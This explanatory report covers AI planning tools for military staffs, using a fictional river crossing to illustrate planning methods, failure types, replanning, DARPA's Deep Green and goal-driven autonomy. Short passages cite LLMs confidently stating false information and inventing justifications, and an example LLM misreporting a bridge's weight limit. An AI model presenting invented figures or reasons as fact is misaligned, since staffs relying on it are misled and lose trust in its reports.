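# AI tools in military planning: unanticipated failures and the modelling of human opponents

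## What do AI planning tools do for a military staff, and what is an unanticipated failure?

In military planning, a commander and staff decide how to carry out a mission, including which units go where, in what order, with what support, and how they respond if the enemy interferes. The staff are officers who specialise in areas such as intelligence, operations and supply, and they mostly produce documents, such as estimates, maps, timetables and orders. AI planning tools do part of this work. Some draft plans, some compare plans, and some play a plan out against a simulated enemy. All of them are decision support systems, meaning software that gives a commander or staff information, predictions or options but does not itself give orders.

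Armies expect parts of their plans to fail and prepare for it, but they can prepare only for failures that somebody has thought of. AI planning tools are similarly limited to the events, units and enemy actions that their builders or users put into them or that their training data contained, and a war will include others.

### How a staff makes a plan

A fictional brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers with 960 vehicles, must finish crossing a river by dawn, at 06:00, to hold a road junction on the far side before enemy reinforcements arrive. It can use either of two bridges, which are half an hour's drive apart, and can reach either by 21:00. The north bridge carries 200 vehicles an hour and the south bridge 120. In military usage, the brigade is blue and the enemy is red.

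Planning starts with mission analysis, in which the staff works out what the mission requires, what limits it and what forces are available. Meanwhile, intelligence officers study the ground and the enemy, and write down what the enemy is likely to do. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) stress in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that if the staff misjudges the enemy's likely actions, manoeuvre plans based on that misjudgement may fail.

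Next the staff develops courses of action. A course of action (COA) is one possible way of carrying out the mission, stating who does what, where, when and why. The brigade has three obvious COAs. It can send everything over the north bridge, which takes 4 hours and 48 minutes. It can send everything over the south bridge, which takes 8 hours. Or it can split and use both bridges, which takes 3 hours.

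The staff then wargames each COA. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players' decisions change what happens next, and at this stage it may be no more than a few officers around a map. Planning material from the Marine Corps Association divides each turn into action, reaction and counteraction. Blue describes its move, the other side responds, and blue responds to that. A red cell presents the enemy's COA, and the turn can also include the reactions of civilians and other actors in the area.

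After the wargame, the staff compares the options. Splitting the brigade is fastest, but red could attack one half before the other could help. The south bridge leaves an hour to spare. The commander picks the north bridge, and the staff writes the orders.

Besides the route, those orders include branches, decision points and sequels. A branch is a prepared alternative within a plan, used if a stated event occurs. Here, if the north bridge is down when the brigade arrives, it crosses at the south bridge. A decision point is the time or place by which the commander must choose. The brigade needs half an hour to drive and eight hours to cross, so it must turn south by 21:30 to meet the dawn deadline. A sequel is a prepared follow-on operation, chosen according to how the current one ends. If the brigade takes the junction with few losses, it pushes on to the next town, and if it gets there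 badly weakened, it digs in and waits.

The orders also state the commander's intent, which is the purpose of the operation and the result the commander wants. *ADP 5-0*, the U.S. Army's manual on the operations process, directs commanders to focus on an operation's purpose more than on the details of how to perform each task. Knowing the purpose helps subordinates adapt when the plan fails. A battalion commander who finds the bridge gone and the radio dead still knows that the bridge was only a way to reach the junction.

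All this takes practice, and units have not always had enough. According to the foreword of the U.S. Army's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook for staffs, trainers at the Combat Training Centers, where American units rehearse, watched units lose the ability to plan in detail over about a decade. A later handbook, the U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, was still meant to reverse bad trends seen in exercises.

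Some officers blame the planning method itself. Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, argue that static planning forces a staff to predict enemy actions well in advance because it leaves little room to respond once fighting starts. They expect groups of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) to let plans adapt continuously. Their argument is about what such software could do and is not based on a trial. They also concede that a force that uses AI mainly to simplify its information may still plan as mechanically as before.

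### Three families of tool

Search and optimisation tools take in a formal description of the problem: a map, the units and their speeds, the constraints, and a score to improve. The program generates candidate plans, discards those that break a constraint, scores the rest and returns the best it has found. In the river example, it would send 600 vehicles north and 360 south. Both columns would finish in exactly three hours, and moving even one vehicle from either column to the other would make the crossing longer. That answer is correct, but the commander rejected it because the score counted hours and left out the danger of dividing the brigade. A planner could add that danger to the score, but only after someone had thought of it and put a number on it.

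Simulations with learned agents need a reward for winning and a simulator that models the terrain, the units and the effects of weapons. Software agents play blue and red through many thousands of runs, and a training method called reinforcement learning adjusts each agent towards the choices that earned reward. The output is a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation in the simulator, or a table of how often each course of action succeeded.

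The red agent in such a simulation is an opponent model, a rule or probability distribution for what the other side will do in each situation. Programmers can also write those rules by hand, and Park and colleagues describe simulations of small units that include leadership, morale and training level. A learned red agent has a clear advantage over hand-written rules because it can find combinations of moves that no programmer listed, but it can build them only from actions the simulator allows. If the simulator lets red destroy a bridge only before the battle, training will never produce a red agent that destroys one halfway through a crossing.

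A large language model (LLM) learns from vast amounts of writing to predict what comes next in a passage. It takes in text such as the order from the higher headquarters, doctrine manuals, intelligence reports and sometimes extracts from maps and databases, and it produces text such as a summary, three draft COAs or an order in the right format. Unlike the other two families, it needs no formal list of events, so a draft may bring up floods or refugees that nobody entered, because people have written about them. A fluent draft may still contain a timetable that doesn't add up or a bridge that doesn't exist, and builders who want to check for such errors have to connect the model to a calculator, a database or a simulator. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that LLMs can present false information with confidence and make up justifications for it.

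Products mix these methods, and the literature has no settled way of classifying them. Park and colleagues sort past work into rule-based systems, models that learn to map raw data directly to an output, and a broad class of newer AI methods that includes LLMs. Their own design combines all three. They also point out that very little public evidence exists on how well complete COA-generating systems perform, because of secrecy.

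### What is in use in 2026

The best-known system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a data fusion and decision support program that the Pentagon used to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

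Claude is one part of Maven (Defense One, 2026), though some early coverage made it sound like the whole system. A language model sits behind an interface that lets users ask questions about operational data in ordinary language (The Soufan Center, 2026).

Nearly all the public detail about Epic Fury concerns target selection, which is a different job from operational planning. Target selection means deciding which objects to strike, in what order and with which weapon, while operational planning means working out what a whole force does over time as an opponent responds. At the river, a targeting tool might rank red's artillery batteries by importance, but the staff would still not know which bridge to use. A planning mistake puts a brigade on the wrong side of a river, whereas a targeting mistake puts the wrong object on a list. Al-Monitor (2026), citing media reports, notes that the places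 US forces hit on the first day included a school in a building that had once served as a military complex. Whether software or people put the school on the list is a separate matter.

Press reports often conflate planning with targeting. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* repeats a Washington Post passage that credits Maven and Claude with turning weeks of "battle planning" into real-time operations, but the work the passage describes is suggesting targets, giving their coordinates and ranking them. Better evidence that planners used AI comes from public remarks by Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the operation. Based on those remarks, Defence Industry Europe reported that AI supported operational planning as well as targeting. It is hard to tell from outside how well it did so. Al-Monitor reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir declined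 to comment on Maven's performance. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes in 38 days, but that figure measures the campaign's pace, not whether its plans would work if the enemy did something new.

Scale AI is developing Thunderforge for operational planning, with US Indo-Pacific Command and US European Command as the intended first users. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on the company's blog, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say that large US plans take two years to write and are often out of date by the time they are printed. They propose agents that would run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test assumptions and courses of action, and plans that would "self-heal" as the battlefield changes. They write that the agents "will be designed to" do this, so in January 2026 it was a vendor's promise about a product in development.

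General-purpose chatbots are the third kind of tool a staff officer might use. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, and its policy calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of their release. Authorisation does not show that anyone uses the models to plan operations, but a chatbot that will summarise a report will also draft a COA if asked. CSET warns that flexible tools can confuse operators and invite misuse when they lack a defined use or guardrails, and this warning applies to chatbots.

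### Four kinds of failure

A plan fails when, carried out as written, it will no longer achieve its purpose. Whether anyone anticipated the failure depends on the planner's model, meaning the set of things that the planner, human or software, treats as possible. Call that set *E*. Many tools score a COA, *a*, in roughly this way:

score(*a*) = sum over every event *e* in *E* of [ probability of *e* × value of *a* if *e* happens ]

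The tool has no entry for an event outside *E*, not even one with a low probability, so the event does not enter the sum. A planner can add a line for "anything else", but then has to guess how each COA would fare against something unspecified. An unanticipated failure is one whose cause is an event that neither the plan nor the planner's model represents.

Four kinds of failure are worth keeping apart, and the brigade can suffer each of them.

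1. A foreseen event. Red destroys the north bridge before the brigade arrives. The staff had listed this, the orders contain a branch for it, and the brigade turns south and is across by 05:30. Suppose the staff had given each bridge a one-in-five chance of being down, independently of the other. The chance that at least one still stands is then 1 − (0.2 × 0.2), or 96%. The plan has met trouble, but trouble that the staff anticipated.

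2. An event outside the planner's model. After weeks of rain a dam fails upstream, and water covers the approach roads to both bridges. The tool's map had a river with fixed banks. Its 96% was a figure for nights on which the river stays where it is, and it assumed that the bridges fail separately, while a flood takes out both together. Running the simulation ten thousand more times would not help, because none of those runs would contain a flood. CSET gives the general form of the problem: AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

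3. An opponent's move outside the model. The tool allows red two options, to defend the north bridge or to destroy it before blue arrives. Red does neither. It lets the crossing begin, waits until 23:00, when 400 vehicles are over, and then destroys the bridge and attacks them. On paper the plan survives. The other 560 vehicles can drive to the south bridge and finish crossing at about 04:10, well before dawn, so a tool that checked only the timetable would raise no alarm. By then the 400 may have lost the battle. An experienced officer could well have thought of this move, but the software had no entry for it.

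4. An error by the tool itself. The engineers' survey puts the limit of the south bridge at 40 tonnes. A language model summarises the survey for the staff and writes 70. The brigade's tanks weigh over 60. Nobody notices until red destroys the north bridge, the brigade follows its branch, and the tanks cannot cross. One wrong number has turned a failure that the staff had prepared for into one that it had not.

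Tool error differs from the other unanticipated failures in that the staff already had the right information. Anyone who compared the summary with the survey would have caught the mistake, unless automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) led them to trust the summary. How often such errors occur depends heavily on the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those figures are a poor guide to the bridge case because the benchmark dates from 2025 and tests what a model recalls from training, whereas the staff's tool was given the survey.

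The same event can belong to different categories. A destroyed bridge is a foreseen event for a staff that has listed it, but an event outside the model for a program whose map treats bridges as permanent. A flood counts as an enemy action rather than a natural event if red opened the dam on purpose. This difference matters in practice because red would time the flood for when half the brigade is over the river. CSET similarly distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. For example, the staff can measure how many vehicles an hour a bridge carries, but it has no comparable way to measure whether red will destroy the bridge.

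Red can also use the tool against its users by feeding it false data. CSET lists deception among the things that skew military data. If red placed a column of dummy tanks near the north bridge, a program that is working correctly could recommend the south bridge, where red is waiting. This counts as an opponent's move because no repair to the program's calculations would have prevented it.

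## How does a plan provide for failures that were foreseen?

AI researchers worked on planning for decades before language models existed. Their work precisely defines words that a staff uses loosely, such as "plan" and "branch", and lets a planner calculate how much a prepared branch is worth.

### A plan as a fixed sequence

The simplest version is the classical planning problem, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. A state describes everything about the situation that the planner's model includes. For the river crossing, it might record where the brigade is, whether each bridge is standing, and the time. An action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the changes it makes. "Cross the north bridge" requires the brigade to be at the north bridge and the bridge to be standing. Its effect is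 that the brigade is on the far bank 4 hours and 48 minutes later. The goal in this example is to hold the road junction by 06:00. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

Classical planning assumes that the planner always knows what state it is in and that every action has exactly one outcome. *FOND Planning for LTLf and PLTLf Goals* (2020) calls these assumptions full observability and determinism. If both hold, nothing can go wrong during execution, so a plan needs no branches.

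As a fixed sequence, the brigade's plan is to drive to the north bridge, cross it, drive to the junction and dig in. If the bridge is down, the brigade can't cross it or carry out the last two actions, because each action depends on the one before. The plan has no instruction for this situation because the planner assumed it could not arise.

### Plans for actions with several outcomes

One remedy is a fixed sequence of actions that works however the uncertain facts turn out, without anyone having to check them. Researchers call this conformant planning. If only the north bridge is in doubt, driving straight to the south bridge is a conformant plan. The brigade finishes at 05:00 instead of 01:48, but the plan works even if the scouts are late and the radios fail. If both bridges are in doubt, no fixed sequence works in every case.

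Contingent planning adds observations, so the plan becomes a tree of alternatives, which a military staff calls branches. For example, a convoy drives to the north bridge and checks whether it is standing. If it is, the convoy crosses. If it is down, the convoy drives to the south bridge and crosses there.

Fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning still assumes that the planner can see the state, but it gives each action a list of possible outcomes, without probabilities. A solution is a policy that gives an action for each state that may come up. *PRP Rebooted* (2023) describes three grades of solution. A weak plan reaches the goal if the outcomes are favourable. A strong plan reaches it in a finite number of steps whatever the outcomes. A strong cyclic plan may revisit states, but the goal can still be reached from every state it can get into.

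"Drive north and cross" is a weak plan. Adding a branch to the south bridge makes it strong, provided that at most one bridge can be down. If the model allows both to be down, the brigade has no strong plan.

Suppose the brigade's engineers also carry a floating bridge. Each time they try to anchor it, it either holds or breaks loose in the current, and if it breaks loose they can try again. "Keep trying until it holds" is a strong cyclic plan. Its guarantee depends on an assumption called fairness, which is that an action repeated indefinitely will sooner or later produce each of its possible outcomes. Fairness doesn't limit how long that takes, and the brigade has only until dawn. If each attempt has an even chance of holding, three in a row will fail one time in eight.

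The fairness assumption is also more reasonable for a river current than for an enemy. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes strong solutions as winning strategies against an adversary and strong cyclic solutions as winning strategies against nature. An enemy artillery battery can cause the bad outcome each time by shelling every attempt. A later section covers opponents who choose the failure in this way.

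Software can write the branches. According to *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018), the FOND planners that work best on large problems solve many classical problems in a loop. The program first finds a weak plan, then looks for any outcome that the plan does not cover and plans again from the resulting state. For the brigade, the first pass gives "drive north and cross", and the second, starting at the destroyed north bridge, gives "drive south and cross". The loop stops when every state that the brigade could reach has a plan.

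Sometimes the program finds a dead end, a state from which no plan reaches the goal. It then has to go back and remove the actions that could lead there. When the loop finishes, the policy covers every outcome on the list.

### Adding probabilities

A staff that demands a guaranteed plan may get no plan. If each bridge is independently down one time in five, both are down 4% of the time, so a strong planner would return no solution for the crossing. A commander would still want to know which plan works 96% of the time and which works 80%.

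A Markov decision process (MDP) answers that question by attaching a probability to each outcome and a reward to each result. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action, and not on how the brigade got there. If tired drivers cross more slowly, then tiredness has to be part of the state. The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(*s*) = max over *a* of [ R(*s*, *a*) + γ × sum over *s′* of P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × V(*s′*) ]

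Here *s* is the present state and *a* is an action available in it. V(*s*) is the value of the state, the total reward the planner can expect from then on if it always chooses the best action. R(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward for the action. P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to the next state *s′*. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Max" means that the planner picks the action with the highest total.

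For the brigade, let the reward be 1 if it is across by dawn and 0 otherwise, and set γ to 1. The value of a state is then the chance of success. To give the planner a choice, suppose that engineers can try to repair a damaged north bridge. Crossing there takes 4 hours and 48 minutes, so the engineers must finish the repair by 01:12. They have an even chance of doing so if they start at 21:00 and no chance if they start later.

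The planner calculates backwards from the end. If the north bridge is destroyed, waiting for the engineers has a 0.5 chance of success and driving south has a 0.8 chance, so the planner chooses to drive south. The chance of success when driving north at the start is therefore (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.96. Including the branch for a destroyed bridge raises the plan's chance of success from 80% to 96%.

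This assumes that the planner knows the state, but nobody at the north bridge can see the south bridge. A partially observable MDP replaces the known state with a belief, which is a probability for each state that the brigade might be in, and updates that belief with every report. Suppose a drone looks at the south bridge by night and reports correctly nine times in ten. If it reports the bridge standing, the chance that the bridge is standing rises from 80% to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02), or 97%. If it reports the bridge down, that chance falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, and waiting for the engineers, at 50%, becomes the better choice.

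So the drone's report can change the decision, and the model estimates how much this improves the chance of success. With the drone, a brigade that finds the north bridge down succeeds 85% of the time instead of 80%, and the operation's overall chance of success rises from 96% to 97%. A staff could use these figures to decide whether the drone would do more good elsewhere. But the updating rule multiplies old probabilities by new evidence, so a state that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Even if the drone filmed water over both roads, the model would still include only states in which they are dry.

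### What fallbacks are worth

Most operations have more than one step that can fail. If an operation has six steps, and each works 95% of the time independently of the others, the whole sequence works 0.95⁶, or 73.5%, of the time. The plan therefore fails more than one time in four, even though each step looks safe.

If each step has a fallback that rescues 80% of failures, a step fails for good only when its fallback also fails, which happens 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of the time. The operation then succeeds 0.99⁶ of the time, or about 94%. This large gain from six branches explains why armies put so much effort into them.

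Finally, add a cause that nobody listed, such as the dam failure. It has a 5% chance of happening, and when it does, it defeats step and fallback alike. The chance of success is now 0.95 × 0.941, or about 89%. In general,

P(success) = (1 − *c*) × [1 − *f* × (1 − *r*)^*k*]^*n*

where *c* is the chance of the unlisted common cause, *f* the chance that a step fails, *r* the share of failures that one fallback rescues, *k* the number of fallbacks for each step and *n* the number of steps. More fallbacks bring the part in square brackets closer to 1, but they don't affect *c*.

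| Fallbacks for each step | Success rate the planner calculates | Success rate with the unlisted cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 69.8% |
| One | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Two | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Three | 99.8% | 94.8% |

Adding more branches never lifts the last column above 95%. The planner's estimate also becomes more misleading as the plan improves. With one fallback for each step, the true failure rate is a little under twice what the planner calculates. With three, the calculated rate is about one in 400 operations and the true rate is about one in 19, because almost all the remaining risk comes from outside the model. To raise the 95% limit, the staff needs something that the common cause does not also defeat. Spare time or an uncommitted reserve may work, since neither is tied to one named failure.

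The percentages are invented, and the assumption that failures are independent is optimistic. In a real operation, a late start makes every later step harder, so failures tend to occur together even when the staff has listed all of them.

The number of branches also grows quickly with the number of steps. If each of ten steps can turn out in four ways, the operation has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories. An officer who spent a minute on each, without sleeping, would need about two years. A policy saves some of this work because many histories end in the same state. For example, a brigade that is at the south bridge at 21:30 can use the same instructions however it got there. But the number of states grows quickly too, and a model with only 20 yes-or-no facts also has 1,048,576 possible states. Every real plan therefore leaves out most branches, including many that someone could have foreseen.

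### Replanning instead of branching

The alternative is to prepare no branches, start with a simple plan, and make a new one when it fails. In 2004, when the International Planning Competition first included a probabilistic track, this approach did much better than specialists had expected. The organisers' paper, *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005), reports that most of the entries were Markov decision process (MDP) solvers, but the winner, FF-Replan, ignored the probabilities.

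*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that turns an uncertain planning problem into a classical one by keeping only the most likely outcome of each action. A fast classical planner called FF then finds a sequence of actions. The program carries out the sequence until something happens that the simplified problem did not include, then calls FF again from the new state. A later version keeps all the outcomes but treats each as a separate action, so FF can plan with whichever outcome is most useful for reaching the goal.

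The competition gave each planner up to 30 attempts at a problem. FF-Replan succeeded every time on seven of the nine block-stacking problems and on all five delivery problems. Failures in both kinds of problem are easy to recover from, because a dropped block can be picked up again and a truck in the wrong city can drive on from there.

FF-Replan did badly on a problem about flat tyres. A car can take either of two routes, only one of which has spare tyres, and it is stuck if it gets a flat without a spare. FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, while another entrant reached it in all 30. The version of FF-Replan that won the competition had deleted the burst tyre from the problem as the less likely outcome. The later version, which could in effect choose for the tyre not to burst, also scored 7.

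Yoon and colleagues called FF-Replan's failure to consider an action's several possible outcomes its biggest weakness, and they attributed much of its success to competition problems that were too easy. But planners that did reason about probabilities were not always better. In a block-stacking problem where blocks can explode, the two versions of FF-Replan succeeded in 3 and 5 of 30 attempts, and every other planner scored zero.

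Little and Thiébaux (2007) replied to Yoon and colleagues at the same conference, in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*. They described a class of "probabilistically interesting" problems, in which replanning can do much worse than planning that weighs the possible outcomes beforehand. In these problems, an early choice cannot be undone. A replanner makes a new plan from wherever it is, which does not help if it has already reached a dead end.

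The river crossing can be either sort of problem. In its original form, a brigade that finds the north bridge down can turn round and drive south, so a replanner succeeds 96% of the time, as often as a plan with a branch. Now suppose that the last stretch of road to the north bridge is a causeway too narrow for the tank transporters to turn round on. A replanner compares a finish at 01:48 by the north bridge with one at 05:00 by the south bridge, and sends the brigade north. The north bridge is down one time in five, which leaves the brigade stuck, so the plan works 80% of the time. A planner that weighs the possible outcomes sends the brigade south first. If the south bridge is down, the brigade can still drive north, arrive at 21:30 and cross by 02:18. That plan works 96% of the time, but the brigade usually finishes about three hours later.

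Replanning also takes time when little is left. FF often needed only seconds, but a staff has to agree on a new plan, write orders and get them to every unit. Unless the staff has prepared a branch, so that the route south is already on everyone's map and military police are at the crossroads, it has to do everything in the half hour before the brigade must turn south. The advantage of replanning is that the staff works only on the failure that happened, whereas most of the branches it could have prepared would have gone unused.

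### Deep Green

In 2007 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, set out to combine the two approaches. Its Deep Green programme was to produce software that explored possible futures, tracked which of them the battle was approaching, and alerted the staff to prepare a branch before that future arrived. *DARPA seeks industry ideas for 'Deep Green'* (Washington Technology, 2007) quotes the agency's promise that a commander "rarely reaches a point on the operation at which he has no options".

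Colonel John Surdu, Deep Green's programme manager, had served in a brigade headquarters, where he saw events overturn plans before anyone could carry them out. In AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, he defines surprise as a point in a battle where the commander has no options, and expects Deep Green to make it much rarer. Surprise in this sense differs from an unanticipated failure, because a commander with a large reserve may meet an event that nobody listed and still have several good choices.

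The design had three main parts:

- Commander's Associate would turn an officer's hand-drawn sketch and spoken comments into a course of action.
- Blitzkrieg would play the options of all sides against each other. Older combat models mostly produced a spread of casualty figures around an average, whereas Blitzkrieg was meant to produce futures that differed in kind. When two forces met, one might collapse quickly, one might break off and leave the other to decide whether to pursue, or both might withdraw with heavy losses.
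- Crystal Ball would compare those futures with reports from the battle, update their probabilities, drop the ones that had become very unlikely and ask the staff for new options where trouble was growing.

People were to supply most of the options. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid* quotes DARPA's explanation: "Leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action." The agency planned to add machine-generated options later, starting with variations on those that officers had drawn. According to AFCEA, DARPA's first-phase target was for the software to analyze three options for friendly and enemy forces within 30 minutes. By the end of the third phase, the limit was to be three minutes.

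In a design study that DARPA funded before the programme began, a Marine battalion defends a river with three bridges against a larger mechanised force (Goldman, Nelson and colleagues, 2007, *Deep Green Seedling Language for Investigating Myriad Eventualities (LIME)*). The staff expects the enemy to attack at two of the bridges. The study also considers attacks at every other combination of bridges and a crossing in amphibious vehicles. Each attack can be hasty or deliberate, which makes 16 enemy options. The battalion also doesn't know whether the fog will clear, whether the enemy has spotted its reconnaissance company, how fast that company will withdraw or how much air support will arrive. Even if each of those four uncertainties has only two possible outcomes, before the fighting begins the software already has 16 × 16 = 256 cases to consider.

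In the scenario, the commander of the reconnaissance company wrongly believes that the enemy has not seen him. The software would still explore what happens if the enemy has, because "the enemy has spotted the company" is on the list of contingencies. Goldman and colleagues also insist that the software must allow for a wider range of enemy action than the intelligence officer assumes.

They also raise an objection to their own design. A stronger enemy has some disastrous countermove to every friendly plan, so a commander who saw all the futures might never decide on anything. They answer that the software should show where the good and bad futures diverge, and whether some sign would be visible before that point. In their example, the main enemy force attacks the middle bridge, the system reports that an enemy crossing there is becoming more likely, and the commander sketches new options.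 He could send a company to reinforce the defenders, attack the enemy's flank over another bridge, commit his tanks, or have aircraft destroy the bridge.

Deep Green would have kept the number of cases manageable by dropping unlikely futures. This is risky because the staff would get no more prompts about a future once the software had dropped it, and none at all about a future that Blitzkrieg never generated. Goldman and colleagues wanted the system to keep modelling attacks that it ranked as unlikely, which is safer but brings back the problem of too many cases.

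DARPA awarded contracts worth $6.6 million to SAIC and $5.2 million to BAE Systems, each for a complete system, and hired Applied Research Associates to test the results. Its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) lists what existed after the 2009 budget year: tools for sketching and speech, fast models that generated possible futures, software that evaluated those futures, and an interface that showed the later effects of a decision. DARPA planned to join the main parts into a first prototype in 2010, and to hold exercises against "a live, intelligent enemy" and make a complete handover to the Army's command systems in 2011. It spent $10.9 million in 2009 and expected to spend another $37 million over the following two years.

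In February 2012 DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* attributed a fall in spending partly to the "completion" of Deep Green. This indicates that the work had ended, but not that the exercises against a live enemy took place or that the Army adopted the system. The sketching and speech interface lasted longer. A company called Adapx developed it into Sketch-Thru-Plan, which Army and Marine Corps organisations adopted for uses such as planning exercises. It lets officers enter a plan much faster than with the older menus, but it does not generate possible futures or warn when one is approaching.

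## Can a planning tool notice and repair a failure that nobody listed?

Deep Green would have warned a staff about futures that its software had already generated. Handling a failure outside that set requires software that can detect a problem nobody described to it. To repair the failure, the software has to detect that the world differs from its prediction, explain the difference, revise its model or its goal, and make a new plan in the time left.

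Suppose the brigade begins crossing the north bridge at 21:00, and soon afterwards the dam fails and water starts to cover the approach roads. The tool's map still shows the river with fixed banks. Its timetable predicts that 200 vehicles will be across by 22:00, but units report only 80. The tool can detect this shortfall even though nobody entered a flood as a possibility, because it only has to compare the prediction with the report.

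Explaining the shortfall is harder. A breakdown on the ramp, a traffic jam, shelling and rising water could all produce the same number. Suppose the tool attributes it to a breakdown. At 80 vehicles an hour, the remaining 880 would need another 11 hours, so the tool sends them to the south bridge, where they should finish at 05:50. The new plan appears to save the mission, but the real cause is flooding, which has also covered the south bridge's approach road. If the tool had identified the flooding, it would have marked both bridges as closed and perhaps changed the goal, for example to bringing the 80 vehicles back.

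Detection also fails if the tool tracks the wrong quantity. A count of vehicles would give no warning of red's attack at 23:00.

### How often an alarm is right

Researchers call the first step execution monitoring, which means comparing a plan's predictions with sensor readings and reports while the plan is under way. FF-Replan did a simple version of this, replanning whenever an outcome was missing from its simplified problem. Its observations were accurate because the competition gave it the exact state. Battlefield reports arrive late and contain errors, so a monitor has to tolerate small differences, and the tolerance will sometimes be too loose or too tight.

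Take a monitor that catches 90% of real breaks in a plan and raises a false alarm on 5% of the checks it makes while the plan is sound. Suppose that one check in a hundred coincides with a real break. In 10,000 checks there are 100 real breaks, and the monitor catches 90 of them. The other 9,900 checks produce 495 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is right is therefore

90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%

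A staff that ran 100 checks in a night would get about six alarms, one of them real. At 20 minutes each, officers would spend nearly two hours investigating the alarms, and after five false ones they might not investigate the sixth. If breaks were rarer, at one in a thousand checks, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real.

| Monitor | Real breaks caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 9,900 sound checks | Share of alarms that are right |
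|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Wider tolerance (catches 70%, false-alarms on 1%) | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| Two such monitors that must agree | 81 | 25 | 77% |

The last row, which looks best, assumes that the two monitors make their mistakes independently. If both use pictures from the same drone, fog can cause both to make mistakes at the same time. Red can also cause false alarms deliberately by moving a few vehicles every night until blue's officers stop paying attention to the alarms.

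Many differences from the plan don't matter to the mission. A column that runs 20 minutes late but will still cross before dawn needs no new plan. A monitor that checks whether the goal is still within reach, not only whether the timetable has slipped, would raise fewer pointless alarms.

### Goal-driven autonomy

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha built a program called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), which they describe in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (2010). ARTUE uses goal-driven autonomy, which has four steps. The program compares each observation with what its plan predicted, looks for a cause of any mismatch, forms a new goal if the cause requires one, and decides which of its goals to pursue next. Ordinary replanning keeps the original goal, whereas ARTUE can drop or postpone it.

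The researchers tested ARTUE in a Navy training simulation. In one scenario, a ship is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a storm begins. The ship should then take shelter and rescue people from a sinking vessel. ARTUE performed well, and it did worse when the researchers removed any of its components. The plan did not anticipate the storm, but McKenney and Ruml (2023) point out in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* that ARTUE's new goals came from rules already written for that setting, with priorities fixed in advance.

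Sea trials had the same limitation. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes an underwater vehicle that was surveying an area, as it would when searching for mines, when a simulated surface vessel appeared. If the vehicle detected only engine noise, it recorded a contact and carried on. If it detected sonar pings, it classified the vessel as hostile, retreated to a safe point and resumed the survey once the pings stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six in the water. The researchers had decided beforehand that retreat was the right response to a ping, so the trials tested whether the vehicle could recognise a ping and apply the rule.

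A third program, for air combat beyond visual range, comes closer to handling unlisted events. It commanded four simulated aircraft against four flown by RIPR, a program designed with the help of former fighter pilots. Aha reports that it won 165 of 200 fights and lost 5. It most often set a new goal when the current plan's predictions failed, whatever the cause. However, its tactics came from a library of templates that air combat experts had supplied, so it could notice an unlisted event but could respond only with a tactic from that library.

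McKenney and Ruml argue that a program doesn't need a separate system for choosing goals. They propose hindsight optimisation, which generates many possible versions of the present situation, plans in each, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. They tested it on a seven-by-seven grid, where a Navy ship protects four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines. Over 200 random layouts, it beat fixed patrols and a rule for rushing to any ship under attack, and lost only to a version that could see the submarines. The ship started patrolling, although no rule required it. It did this with a slightly wrong model of how submarines pick their targets.

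This is decent evidence that good planning can replace many hand-written reactions, though McKenney and Ruml did not run their planner against ARTUE. The imagined situations could still contain only what the programmers had allowed for, which included a submarine in any square but not an aircraft. In more recent work on goal-driven systems, *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) moves some way towards McKenney and Ruml's view by handling changes of goal and ordinary planning in a single formalism.

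### Looking for the missing assumption beforehand

A staff can also search a plan for assumptions before anything goes wrong. Military planners already do some of this. The joint doctrine discussed in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) separated facts, such as verified force positions, from assumptions. But many unwelcome surprises come from an assumption that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making, according to RAND's summary of James Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002).

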